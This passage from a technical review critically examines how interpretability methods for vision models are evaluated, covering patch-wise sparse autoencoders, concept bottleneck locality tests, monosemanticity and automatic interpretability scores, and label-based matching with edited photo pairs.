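The comparison has no standard SAE, so it can't show whether the masks do better than ordinary dictionary learning. It also covers only three fairly shallow layers of one network. Ding and colleagues leave out deeper layers because features there are "spatially fused and lack clear localization". That is reasonable, but the edits that corrected gender errors in the vision transformer worked best in deep layers, where localisation was not measured.

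### Maps from patch-wise SAEs

An SAE that encodes each patch separately produces a map for every latent without any masks. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP with a method called PatchSAE. The version of CLIP it uses divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and PatchSAE has 49,152 latents for the output of the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers. A latent's strengths across the patches serve as a soft mask, and the number of patches where it is active is used as its strength for the whole image.

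One latent was active on the hen in each of two pictures with different styles and backgrounds, while other latents marked things in only one picture, such as a net. Another latent detected the printed word "MILK". The maps of where these latents were active look convincing, but Lim and colleagues present them as examples and do not measure their overlap with outlines of the objects.

The PatchSAE experiments tested whether the latents matter for classification. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet images correctly with its own activations, 64.82% with PatchSAE's reconstructions, and 0.1% with every latent turned off. Removing the latents most often active for a class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing a similar number of random latents had little effect. This test removes a latent from all patches at once, so it would give the same result even if the latents' maps marked the wrong places.

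Lim and colleagues' main conclusion from PatchSAE is that adapting CLIP to a new task with a few learned tokens mostly connects existing concepts to new classes. On a dataset of flowers, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88% on the classes used for tuning, yet almost exactly the same latents were strongly active for each class as before. The main exception was a dataset of satellite images, where about four latents per class became strongly active.

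### Why a patch can hold evidence from elsewhere

PatchSAE's maps come from a layer where self-attention has already mixed the patches eleven times. Leaving out some details, attention changes the activation xᵢ of patch i to

xᵢ + Σⱼ A_ij V xⱼ

where V is a learned matrix and the weights A_ij are positive and add up to 1. The sum covers every patch in the image, so a chin patch can receive information about a necktie in a single layer. If each layer replaced just 10% of a patch's content with content from other patches, only 31% of the original would remain after eleven layers. Real layers add content instead of replacing it, so this is only a rough picture. But a latent's map shows where information is stored at that layer, which may not be where it came from.

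In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace a latent's activation on one patch back through the SAE and the vision transformer to find its source, dividing the credit among the patches of the input image. In one picture, a latent they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but most of the credit went to some spilled pills. The latent was active only if the picture also contained a frowning face. Someone who looked only at its activation map might have concluded that it detects floors.

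They checked the method with an insertion test. They added patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance and measured how quickly the latent's activation recovered. It recovered faster with patches ordered by credit than with patches ordered by the latent's own strength. The test measures evidence more directly than a map does, although a few patches on a blank image are unlike the images the model was trained on.

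Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents at each layer of a larger CLIP model and counted those whose strongest patches did not match their evidence. Such latents were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where there were about 14. With a sample of 100, the true share at layer 22 could plausibly be 8 to 22%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because these were Matryoshka SAEs, whose earliest latents tend to represent the broadest concepts.

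### Latents that move when the picture shifts

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, propose an automatic way to separate latents with local evidence from latents with global evidence. They take two crops of an image, the second shifted one patch down and one patch to the right. Where the crops overlap, each patch has the same pixels in both but a different grid position and partly different surroundings. If a latent depends only on what a patch shows, its map over the overlap should be the same in both crops.

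They compare the two maps using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. The *contextual dependency score* is this distance divided by the diagonal of the overlap, averaged over the five images that activate the latent most. In the CLIP model that PatchSAE uses, the overlap is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. If all of a latent's activation moved from a man's chin to a patch of sky eight columns and six rows away, the distance would be 10 and the score for that image 0.54.

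Most latents had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at higher scores. For each model, Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the low scores and these peaks, and called the latents below it local and the others global. In the three CLIP models they tested, 15 to 32% of the latents were global. Many global latents are active mainly on *outlier tokens*, a few patches with unusually large activations. Earlier work found that these patches often show plain background and that the model uses them to store information about the whole image. A one-patch shift can change which patches the model uses this way.

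Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting its part of the reconstruction from the patch activations and training linear probes on what remained. The segmentation task assigns a class to every pixel, and its score is the average IoU across classes, in percent. The last model is a version of CLIP L/14 that takes larger images.

| Model | Removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation |
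|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | Nothing | 74.8 | 25.9 |
| CLIP B/16 | Global latents | 75.5 | 26.0 |
| CLIP B/16 | Local latents | 64.9 | 11.7 |
| CLIP L/14 | Nothing | 80.8 | 26.7 |
| CLIP L/14 | Global latents | 81.3 | 26.4 |
| CLIP L/14 | Local latents | 78.3 | 13.9 |
| CLIP L/14, 336 pixels | Nothing | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| CLIP L/14, 336 pixels | Global latents | 82.1 | 24.0 |
| CLIP L/14, 336 pixels | Local latents | 82.9 | 15.5 |

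Segmentation clearly depends on the local latents. Depth estimates also became less accurate without them, and DINOv2 and two other model families gave similar results for both tasks. But the local group has two to six times as many latents as the global one, so removing it also removes more of the activation, which could explain the losses. Removing random groups of the same sizes would test this. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because classification accuracy in the third model rose when the local latents were removed.

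A low score shows that a latent's position is stable, but not which parts of the image the latent relies on. The two crops share 169 of their 196 patches, so most of the context is the same in both. A beard latent that relied on the whole face, or even on the necktie, could stay on the chin in both crops and score near zero. Finding where a latent's evidence comes from requires covering parts of the image. A high score is more informative, because it indicates that the latent's map is a poor guide to what the latent represents.

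### Grouping patches instead of drawing masks

Masks are expensive if people draw them and unreliable if a model does, so some methods use the structure of the image instead. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text together. They divide each image into groups of patches that attend strongly to each other and lie close together, then add two penalties to a TopK SAE. Let s_jg be the square root of the number of patches in group g on which latent j is active. With N latents and G groups, the penalties are

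exclusive sparsity = (1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g s_jg)²

group sparsity = (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ s_jg

The first penalty encourages each latent to be active in only one group of patches. If a latent is active on four patches, its term is (√4)² = 4 when they are all in the same group, (√2 + √2)² = 8 when they are split evenly between two groups, and 16 when they are in four different groups. The second penalty encourages the patches of a group to share latents. One latent that is active on all four patches of a group adds 2 to the group's sum, while four latents that are active on one patch each add a total of 4.

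To test the result, Liao and colleagues take the best IoU between each active latent's map and any group in the image, then average. At layer 15 this rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. They also tried each penalty alone and measured how consistently the patches of a group activated the same latents:

| Penalties | Overlap with groups | Consistency within groups |
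|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive sparsity | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group sparsity | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The combination is a compromise, with less overlap than exclusive sparsity alone and less consistency than the ordinary SAE. A larger problem is that the same procedure produces the groups used for training and for scoring. Liao and colleagues call these groups ground truth, but no person drew them, so a higher overlap shows that the penalties achieved their aim but doesn't show that the latents match objects.

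The monosemanticity score is a more independent check, and the results are mixed. Liao and colleagues report that it rose at every layer for latents that respond to both images and text. For latents that respond only to images, it fell at three of the four layers, and these latents became much more common. Averaging the image scores over both kinds, weighted by how common each kind is, gives an increase at layer 5 (from 0.51 to 0.54) but small decreases at layers 10, 15 and 20.

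Exclusive sparsity also penalises concepts that belong in several places. Two bearded men in one photograph would normally fall into different groups, so a latent that detected both beards would be penalised more than a latent that detected only one. In one of the paper's examples, the new SAE distinguished between individual people, while the ordinary one had a single latent for "person". Liao and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it would be a fault for anyone who wanted the general concept.

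*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) smooths CLIP's patch activations before training the SAE. It replaces each patch's activations with a mixture of those from similar patches, with similarity learned from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. This suppresses isolated errors, and the paper reports better-localised concepts than earlier methods. However, smoothing also mixes information between patches, so a neater map is not evidence that the latent depends on the part of the image it highlights.

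### Which part of the bird a concept score depends on

Most work on which parts of an image determine a concept's score has studied concept bottleneck models, whose users are supposed to inspect and correct scores such as the one for "black wing". Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered parts of images and measured how much the concept scores changed. A concept's score should change a lot when the part it describes is covered and hardly at all when an unrelated part is covered.

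| Dataset | Model | Change, relevant part covered | Change, unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Raman and colleagues found that on CUB, it made almost no difference which part they covered. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when a black patch hid the tail. They think the model inferred the colour from the body or head. The larger difference on COCO fits this explanation, since a bowl predicts a spoon less reliably than a bird's head predicts its tail colour.

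Concept scores can depend on the wrong part of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues made simple images in which the shape on the left, a square or a triangle, was independent of the shape on the right. A seven-layer bottleneck model predicted every shape correctly. Covering the relevant shape changed the model's scores by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.05 for an unrelated shape, so the model seemed to use the right region. But changes outside that region, chosen to mislead the model, could move a score from one extreme to the other. Such changes are unlikely to occur by accident, so the covering test is more relevant to ordinary use.

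*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to the labels. Most work on CUB, like that of Rocchi and colleagues, uses one set of concept labels for each species. These labels match the annotations of individual images only about 82% of the time, and they often differ because the part is hidden or out of view. Yet standard bottlenecks agree with the species labels about 95% of the time. A model that reported only what is visible could not do this, so the models must partly be recognising the species and returning its usual concepts.

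To see which part provides the evidence, Saralajew and colleagues built a bottleneck in which every concept score depends on a single square of 33 by 33 pixels. They then checked whether the highest-scoring square was near the right body part. With species-level labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail, because the head predicts the species well. With labels for individual images, the highest-scoring square was near the right part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. Restricting each score to a small region therefore makes the model's evidence easy to find, but does not ensure that it comes from the right part.

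Blurring parts of the bird gave similar results. In the restricted model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135. In a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by just 0.034, about 0.017 more than blurring a random region. But the same blur changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using the blurred part even though the concept score barely changed.

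Saralajew and colleagues cite a benchmark in which most concepts in standard bottlenecks failed a similar pointing test with eight different vision networks. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), most of the heatmaps shown for bottlenecks trained without concept labels highlight irrelevant regions or several parts at once, though these are selected examples.

A small number of location labels can correct much of this. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) adds a concept bottleneck to DINOv3 with a separate attention map for each of 12 body parts, so a wing concept can use only the wing's map. Without location labels, the maps did not line up with the right parts. Labeling the parts in about 27 training images, 0.5% of the total, raised pointing accuracy from near chance to about three quarters of the level reached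 with every image labeled. Species classification accuracy stayed within a point of a fully supervised baseline throughout, so it does not show whether the concepts are tied to the right place.

This design controls which patches are used to compute a concept score, but those patches come from the end of a vision transformer, after attention has mixed information between them. A wing patch may contain enough information about the head to predict the wing's colour, and the map would still pass a pointing test. Blurring the wing, as Saralajew and colleagues did, would be a better test.

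## Scores that need no concept labels

Testing the concept "black wing" by covering a bird's wing requires an annotation of where the wing is. Few image collections have such annotations, so researchers mostly compare vision SAEs using scores that need none. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, judges changes to TopK SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and by the monosemanticity score (MS), which measures how similar a latent's images are. Each of these scores relies on an assumption about what makes a good dictionary, rather than on labels.

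### Reconstruction, sparsity and the shape of the dictionary

The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of variance that the SAE explains:

R² = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

Here ā is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. Treating R² as a sign of interpretability assumes that an SAE with few active latents can reconstruct well only by finding the model's own concepts.

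This assumption is weak for rare concepts. If goatees appear on 0.1% of patches and account for a tenth of the variance on those patches, they contribute about 0.01% of the total variance. An SAE could miss them completely and still have an R² of 0.9999.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap between reconstruction and recovery of the true directions can be. The paper used artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE reconstructed the activations with an R² of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all from among the most common directions.

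Sparsity is the share of latents active on an input. A low share means there are fewer active latents to read, but merging "beard" and "necktie" into one latent also reduces their number.

Coherence is the highest absolute cosine between any two atoms:

coherence = max |d_k · d_l|, over all pairs with k ≠ l

Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in a dictionary. Low coherence is supposed to mean that the atoms represent different things. But one pair of near-duplicates among thousands of atoms pushes the score close to 1, and random atoms score low. By my calculation, 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.21.

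Connectivity is the share of pairs of latents that are active together in at least one image. Chiaburu and colleagues mark lower values as better, but they also describe a high value as a sign that concepts can combine in many ways, so it is unclear which direction is better. The score also saturates easily, because a single shared image is enough for a pair to count. If each of 5,000 images activated 1,000 of 12,288 latents at random, the average pair would be active together in about 33 images, and connectivity would be practically 1.

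### The monosemanticity score

MS looks at the images instead of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* defines it for one latent as

MS = Σ sᵢsⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ sᵢsⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The vector eᵢ is image i's activation in a separate model that acts as judge, usually DINOv2. The weight sᵢ is the latent's strength on the image, rescaled so that the weakest image gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

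Suppose three photographs have weights of 1, 1 and 0.2. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the third has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of them. The score is (0.8 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. The third photograph gets little weight because it barely activates the latent.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to SAEs trained on several vision models. In the last layer of CLIP, the original neurons all scored about 0.01. About 90% of the latents in a Matryoshka SAE with no more latents than dimensions scored higher. Allowing fewer active latents raised the average further, but at a cost in reconstruction:

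| Active latents allowed (K) | R² | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Wider dictionaries had higher top scores, up to 1.00 at an expansion factor of 64 (64 times as many latents as dimensions). For BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.19 as the expansion factor went from 1 to 4, then fell to 0.13 at 64. Top scores rise partly because a wider dictionary has more latents that could score highly, and a latent that is active on only two nearly identical photographs can reach 1.00.

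The comparison with CLIP's own neurons also favors SAE latents. A latent is zero on most images, while a neuron's values spread around a middle value, which the rescaling turns into a weight of perhaps 0.5. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show cats, and a neuron gives those a weight of 1 and all others 0.5. The 1,225 pairs of cats are outweighed by more than a billion other pairs, so the neuron scores about 0.01 even though cats activate it most.

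*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this reading with satellite images. Ordinary dimensions scored no better than a feature that is equally active everywhere. SAEs with frozen decoders achieved 64 to 87% of the trained SAEs' advantage over that baseline, so much of the score came from the sparse code itself. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* even found that MS barely distinguishes trained SAEs from untrained ones.

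The scale also depends on the judge. The original neurons score 0.48 with CLIP as judge and 0.01 with DINOv2. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace this to how closely each model's activations cluster. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, and a latent that is equally active on every image scores exactly the judge's average.

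Raw scores from different judges are not directly comparable, mostly because the judges have different baselines. One set of Matryoshka latents averages 0.23 with DINOv2 as judge and 0.62 with CLIP. As a share of the distance from each judge's baseline to 1, the scores are 0.22 and 0.27.

### What people confirmed

Pach and colleagues checked MS against human judgement with 1,000 questions answered by 71 people. For each question, people saw the images that most strongly activated each of two neurons or latents and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with MS in 82.8% of cases. Agreement rose with the difference between the two scores, from 56.6% when it was below 0.1 to 100% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

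This is good evidence that MS captures large differences in visual consistency, but not that it captures small ones, because 56.6% of 126 pairs is compatible with guessing. The researchers chose the pairs so that every size of difference was about equally common, whereas most latents in an actual SAE have similar, low scores. Averages over thousands of latents are steadier than single comparisons, but a gap such as 0.19 against 0.23 between two SAE designs is still hard to interpret in human terms.

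Filus and Pokuciński also found support for MS when they removed the latents that a linear probe relied on most to recognise a class. Accuracy on that class fell more for SAEs with a higher average MS. When they removed only one latent, the correlation across 18 SAEs was between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the vision model. Sparsity may explain part of this, since SAEs with fewer active latents tend to have a higher MS and also to concentrate a class in fewer latents.

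### Consistent without being the right concept

The study's participants judged whether images belonged together, not whether a latent matched a particular concept, and these two judgments can differ.

Of four photographs, A and B are studio portraits of bearded men, C shows a bearded man hiking, and D is a studio portrait of a clean-shaven man. Any two of the studio portraits have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the hiking photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with each of them. A latent that responds equally to A, B and C is a perfect beard detector among these photographs, and its MS is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.47. A latent that responds to A, B and D detects studio portraits, and its MS is 0.8.

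The first latent is the useful one for editing beards. The second gets a higher MS because MS compares whole images, and beards occur in many kinds of photograph. For the same reason, MS is also higher for narrow concepts than for broad ones and for entangled concepts than for clean ones, so a latent for "beard and necktie in front of a grey wall" would score very well.

Latents with no evident theme can also score high. In one of Filus and Pokuciński's SAEs for DINOv3, a latent whose top-activating images mixed animals, textures, boats and food had an MS of about 0.3, higher than one whose images mixed only islands and musical instruments.

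Their alternative, which needs no judge, describes each image by the set of latents active on it. The similarity of two images is the number of latents they share divided by the number active on at least one of them. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. This corrects for tightly packed activations but makes the problem with context worse. Two studio portraits share latents for lighting, backdrop and clothing that the hiker's photo lacks, so the clean beard latent again gets the lower score.

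### Guessing a concept from captions

The *automatic interpretability score* comes from work on language models. It asks whether a short description of a latent is good enough to predict where the latent will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026:

1. They cut each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have LLaVA describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. The latent's strength in a square is its average over the patches there, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10.
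2. Gemma, a language model from Google, reads the captions and strengths for five of the ten images that activate the latent most. It guesses the concept in one sentence.
3. Gemma then gets the guess and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, without the strengths. It predicts the strength in each of the 160 squares.
4. The latent's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

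A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the latent, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. An SAE's score is the average over up to 200 latents, chosen for their high average strength. These are a small part of the 12,288 latents in each dictionary, and choosing them by strength probably favours latents for common things such as backgrounds.

Unlike MS, this score is based on a concept described in words and on parts of an image, so a beard latent would not score higher just because its images had similar backgrounds. But the score can be high even when the description is wrong. In an example from the paper, Gemma guessed that a latent detected green vegetation, and the latent scored 0.76. Yet one of the squares Gemma was shown contained only sky, and the latent's strength there was 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field. "Whatever is behind the bird" might have been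 a better guess. Correlation also ignores the scale of the predictions, so the score did not drop when Gemma predicted 9 for several squares where the actual strength was 5.

### The user study and the shuffled captions

Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same task, with images instead of captions, to see whether Gemma's scores match human ones. They chose two latents trained on DINOv2 activations of CUB photographs, one for branches and one for water. Participants looked at five images with the strengths marked on them, described the concept, then rated the strength as low, medium or high in each square of ten more images. Sixteen of the 21 participants gave descriptions specific enough to use.

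Six of the 20 test images had no activity, so their correlations are undefined. On the other 14, Gemma's score on an image correlated with people's average score at r = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anything from slight to very close.

Having only two latents limits the study more than the number of images does. Both latents had clear themes that most people found, so the study shows that Gemma and people tend to find the same images easy, but not that they agree on which latents are interpretable. The difference between the two latents could also explain part of the correlation, since Gemma scored 0.88 on water and 0.66 on branches, and people averaged 0.63 and 0.51. Repeating the study with fifty latents, including some with no clear theme, would test the score much better.

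A control with shuffled captions gives firmer support for the narrower claim that Gemma uses the captions, and doesn't get its correlation from a general tendency such as predicting mostly low values. One SAE scored 0.35 with the captions in their proper places, but −0.01 when the researchers shuffled them among the squares.

This control tests the scoring procedure, whereas one by Korznikov and colleagues, for language models, tests the SAE itself. SAEs in which some weights stayed at or near random values scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. So a description can predict a latent well even if training hardly shaped the latent's direction.

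### High reconstruction and low automatic scores

In their main experiment, Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE on patch activations from DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP. The images came from CUB, a part of ImageNet with 100 classes, and Caltech 101, which has photographs of objects from 101 categories. Each row below covers nine combinations of encoder and dataset:

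| SAE | Latents active | R² | Coherence | MS as computed there | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, L1 penalty | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

R² was at least 0.89 in every setting, but every automatic score was below 0.45. Connectivity was at or near 1 in most settings. The researchers count a correlation of 0.6 or more as high, and neither MS nor the automatic score reached that with any other measure. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.33.

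Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind can verify that a vision SAE is interpretable. The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than one might expect from 27 combinations.

One problem is that their formula for MS divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights, as did an early version of the paper that introduced MS. In the example with three photographs, this gives 0.84/3 = 0.28 instead of 0.6. Adding 97 photographs that don't activate the latent leaves the weighted score at 0.6 but reduces their score to 0.0002. A very selective latent therefore scores close to zero however similar its images are. So their MS values can't be compared with those of Pach and colleagues, and the weak correlation with the automatic score is little evidence about the version of MS that people checked.

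The other problem is that two of the three SAE types are barely sparse. They use about 6,100 (half) and 2,460 (20%) of their 12,288 latents to reconstruct activations of only 384 or 768 numbers. An SAE can easily reconstruct so few numbers from so many latents without finding concepts. During training, the basic SAE's encoder shifts each latent's input to average zero, which by itself leaves roughly half the values positive. The L1 penalty seems to have been too weak to change this.

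The basic SAE's atoms may not have moved far from their random starting points either. On all three datasets, its coherence is 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other encoders. Training on different activations should not give the same value to four decimal places, and 0.21 is about what random directions give in 768 dimensions. If the atoms did stay near their starting points, the dictionary with the lowest coherence in the experiment is also the one that learned least.

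This objection doesn't apply to the matching-pursuit SAE, which has about 100 active latents per patch. It had the highest automatic scores on average, 0.35 compared with 0.26 for the basic SAE and 0.08 for TopK. Its scores were still well below 1 despite an excellent R², so that part of the finding stands. The correlations between measures are weaker evidence, because the share of active latents takes essentially three values and they largely compare three designs.

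### Whether the captions are to blame

A low automatic score may not reflect a flaw in the SAE. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that turning a square into a caption discards visual information, and that errors by LLaVA or Gemma also lower the score. A latent could detect goatees perfectly, but if LLaVA describes every hairy chin as "dark, coarse hair", Gemma cannot predict which chins will activate it. The grid also loses information, because a goatee may fill only two of the 16 patches in a square, and averaging over the square then reduces the latent's activation to an eighth.

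Gemma's guesses show signs of this, since their most common words are rather generic. Gemma's size does not seem to be the main limit, because on one SAE the score rose from 0.20 with 2 billion parameters to 0.35 with 12 billion, but was 0.33 with 26 billion. The captions, the grid and the latents themselves remain possible causes.

In the user study, however, people saw the images and still scored lower than Gemma did from captions, which suggests that the captions were good enough for branches and water. Both concepts are large and easy to describe as textures, so captions may not be good enough for a goatee or a striped belly.

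Applying the procedure to a concept whose location is already known would help distinguish between the explanations for the low scores. If the annotated outlines of COCO's umbrellas, treated as a latent, scored only 0.5, then 0.43 would be close to the best possible result. If they scored 0.95, the low scores would mostly be due to the latents. Without such a ceiling, the automatic score is better for ranking SAEs under identical conditions than for concluding that their latents are uninterpretable. Even a ranking could favour SAEs whose latents are easy to describe in words.

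### What these scores can say about hybrid methods

Methods that combine labels with dictionaries are meant to ensure that a latent named "beard" represents beards. R², sparsity, coherence, connectivity and MS can't test whether it does, because none of them uses the latent's name.

Some of these scores can also count against a good hybrid. The free latents can reconstruct whatever the named ones get wrong, so the whole SAE can have a high R² even if its named latents are useless. Atoms for "beard" and "goatee" may rightly overlap, which raises coherence. With b and g as the perpendicular vectors used earlier, an atom along b and one along b + g have a cosine of 0.71. MS would tend to be higher if a user asked for "goatee" instead of "beard", because photographs of the narrower concept usually resemble each other more. CB-SAE's gain of 7.5 to 10% in MS is therefore evidence that its latents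 respond to more similar images, but not that they match the concepts on the user's list.

Gemma chooses the words used in the automatic score, so a supervised latent can score well under a name other than the intended one, as with CLIP-Dissect. Giving Gemma the intended name, instead of having it guess one, would make the test relevant to supervised latents. A "goatee" latent that responds to every beard would then lose points for beards without goatees, provided the captions distinguish the two.

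## Testing concepts against human labels and edited images

A "goatee" latent should be active on photographs that people labelled as showing a goatee and switch off when someone edits the goatee out. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) turn both expectations into scores in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Chiaburu and colleagues, who concluded that no label-free score could verify a vision SAE, cite this work as part of a move towards testing explanations against a known truth.

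The experiments use whole-image activations from CLIP and a small version of DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents, separately on the CUB and COCO photographs. All except the JumpReLU SAEs had a budget of 32 active latents per image. The concepts are CUB's 312 bird attributes and COCO's 80 object categories.

### Matching latents to labels

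The first step is to binarise the latents, so that a latent counts as on for an image if its strength is above zero. The comparison with the labels uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (labelled images where the latent is on) / (all images where it is on + all labelled images)

A latent that is on for exactly the labelled images scores 1. Both false alarms and misses lower the score.

Picking the single best latent for each concept is unfair to an SAE that has split the concept. In the earlier example with three latents that share the beards equally, each has an F1 of only 0.5. Klotz and colleagues therefore let a *coalition* of latents stand for one concept. The coalition counts as on when at least one of its members is on. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), builds it one latent at a time:

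1. Start with an empty coalition and a list of all the images that have the label.
2. Find the latent that best matches the images still on the list.
3. Check whether adding this latent raises the coalition's F1 on the full set of labels. If it doesn't, leave the latent out and stop.
4. Otherwise add it, cross off the images where it is on, and return to step 2 until the coalition reaches its maximum size.

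Suppose an attribute holds in images 1 to 4, and an SAE has three latents:

| Latent | On in images | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.667 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.571 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 0.857 |

FBMP picks C first, which leaves only image 4 on the list. B is the only latent that is on in image 4, so FBMP picks it next. Together, C and B are on in images 1 to 5, which covers all four labelled images with one false alarm and gives an F1 of 8/9, or 0.889. The list is now empty and A can't improve the score, so the algorithm stops. Combining the two latents with the best individual scores, C and A, would have left the F1 at 0.857, because A is only on in images that C already covers.

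This difference is large on real data. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, coalitions of the ten individually best latents had adjusted matching scores of 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048. FBMP reached 0.34 and 0.40 with the same maximum size. (The adjustment corrects for dictionary size, as explained below.)

Step 2 can use any measure of agreement. The recommended measure is F0.5, which resembles F1 but weights false alarms more heavily than misses, because later latents can fill in what an early one misses but can't undo its false alarms. Klotz and colleagues recommend at most three latents per concept, since scores level off beyond that. When they allowed up to 20 on CUB, half of the attributes used five or fewer.

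The paper's formula for the overall score has the symbol for "and" where the algorithm and the text use "or". Using "and" would give an F1 of 0.4, because image 3 is the only image where C and B are both on.

Combining latents with "or" suits splitting and absorption. If a "beard" latent misses goatees, adding a "goatee" latent covers them. But "or" does not suit the example Klotz and colleagues use to motivate coalitions, in which one latent detects stripes and another detects the belly. A coalition of the two would be on for every bird with stripes or a visible belly. With whole-image activations, even requiring both latents would not isolate striped bellies, because a bird with striped wings and a plain belly would activate both.

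### Correcting for dictionary size

A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so the best of them will match a label better by luck alone. The matching scores of untrained SAEs with random weights rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents on both datasets and with both vision models. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

adjusted score = average F1 of the trained SAE − average F1 of the untrained SAE

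They attribute the untrained SAE's score to chance. Some of it is probably real information, because an untrained latent still measures CLIP's activations along a random direction, and images of the same species have similar activations. Either way, subtracting it leaves only what training added. The adjusted score can therefore fall as a dictionary grows, even if the trained SAE's F1 rises, when the untrained SAE's F1 rises faster.

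### Pairs of photographs that differ in one thing

A latent can match a label without detecting the concept. For the COCO category "sports ball", the four photographs that most activated one matched latent all showed tennis, but only two clearly contained a ball. The latent may well respond to tennis courts, which predict balls fairly well in COCO's ordinary photographs. Removing the ball from an image while leaving the court would test this.

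To do this on a large scale, Klotz and colleagues used the image-editing model Flux2 to make two sets of paired photographs. In *synCUB*, one attribute of a bird changes, such as a belly from solid to striped. They gave Flux2 the photograph to edit and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, with instructions to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. In *synCOCO*, they removed all instances of one kind of object. They did not add objects, because that could produce implausible pictures, such as a car in a dining room.

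Flux2 often failed, so the pairs needed checking. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on the original photographs flagged pairs in which it could not confirm the change, and four of the researchers reviewed flagged pairs by hand. For synCOCO, they also reviewed every pair that passed the classifier and rejected 36% of those, mostly because part of the object remained.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
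| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Concepts changed | 43 attributes | 79 categories |
| Kept pairs all checked by a person | No | Yes |

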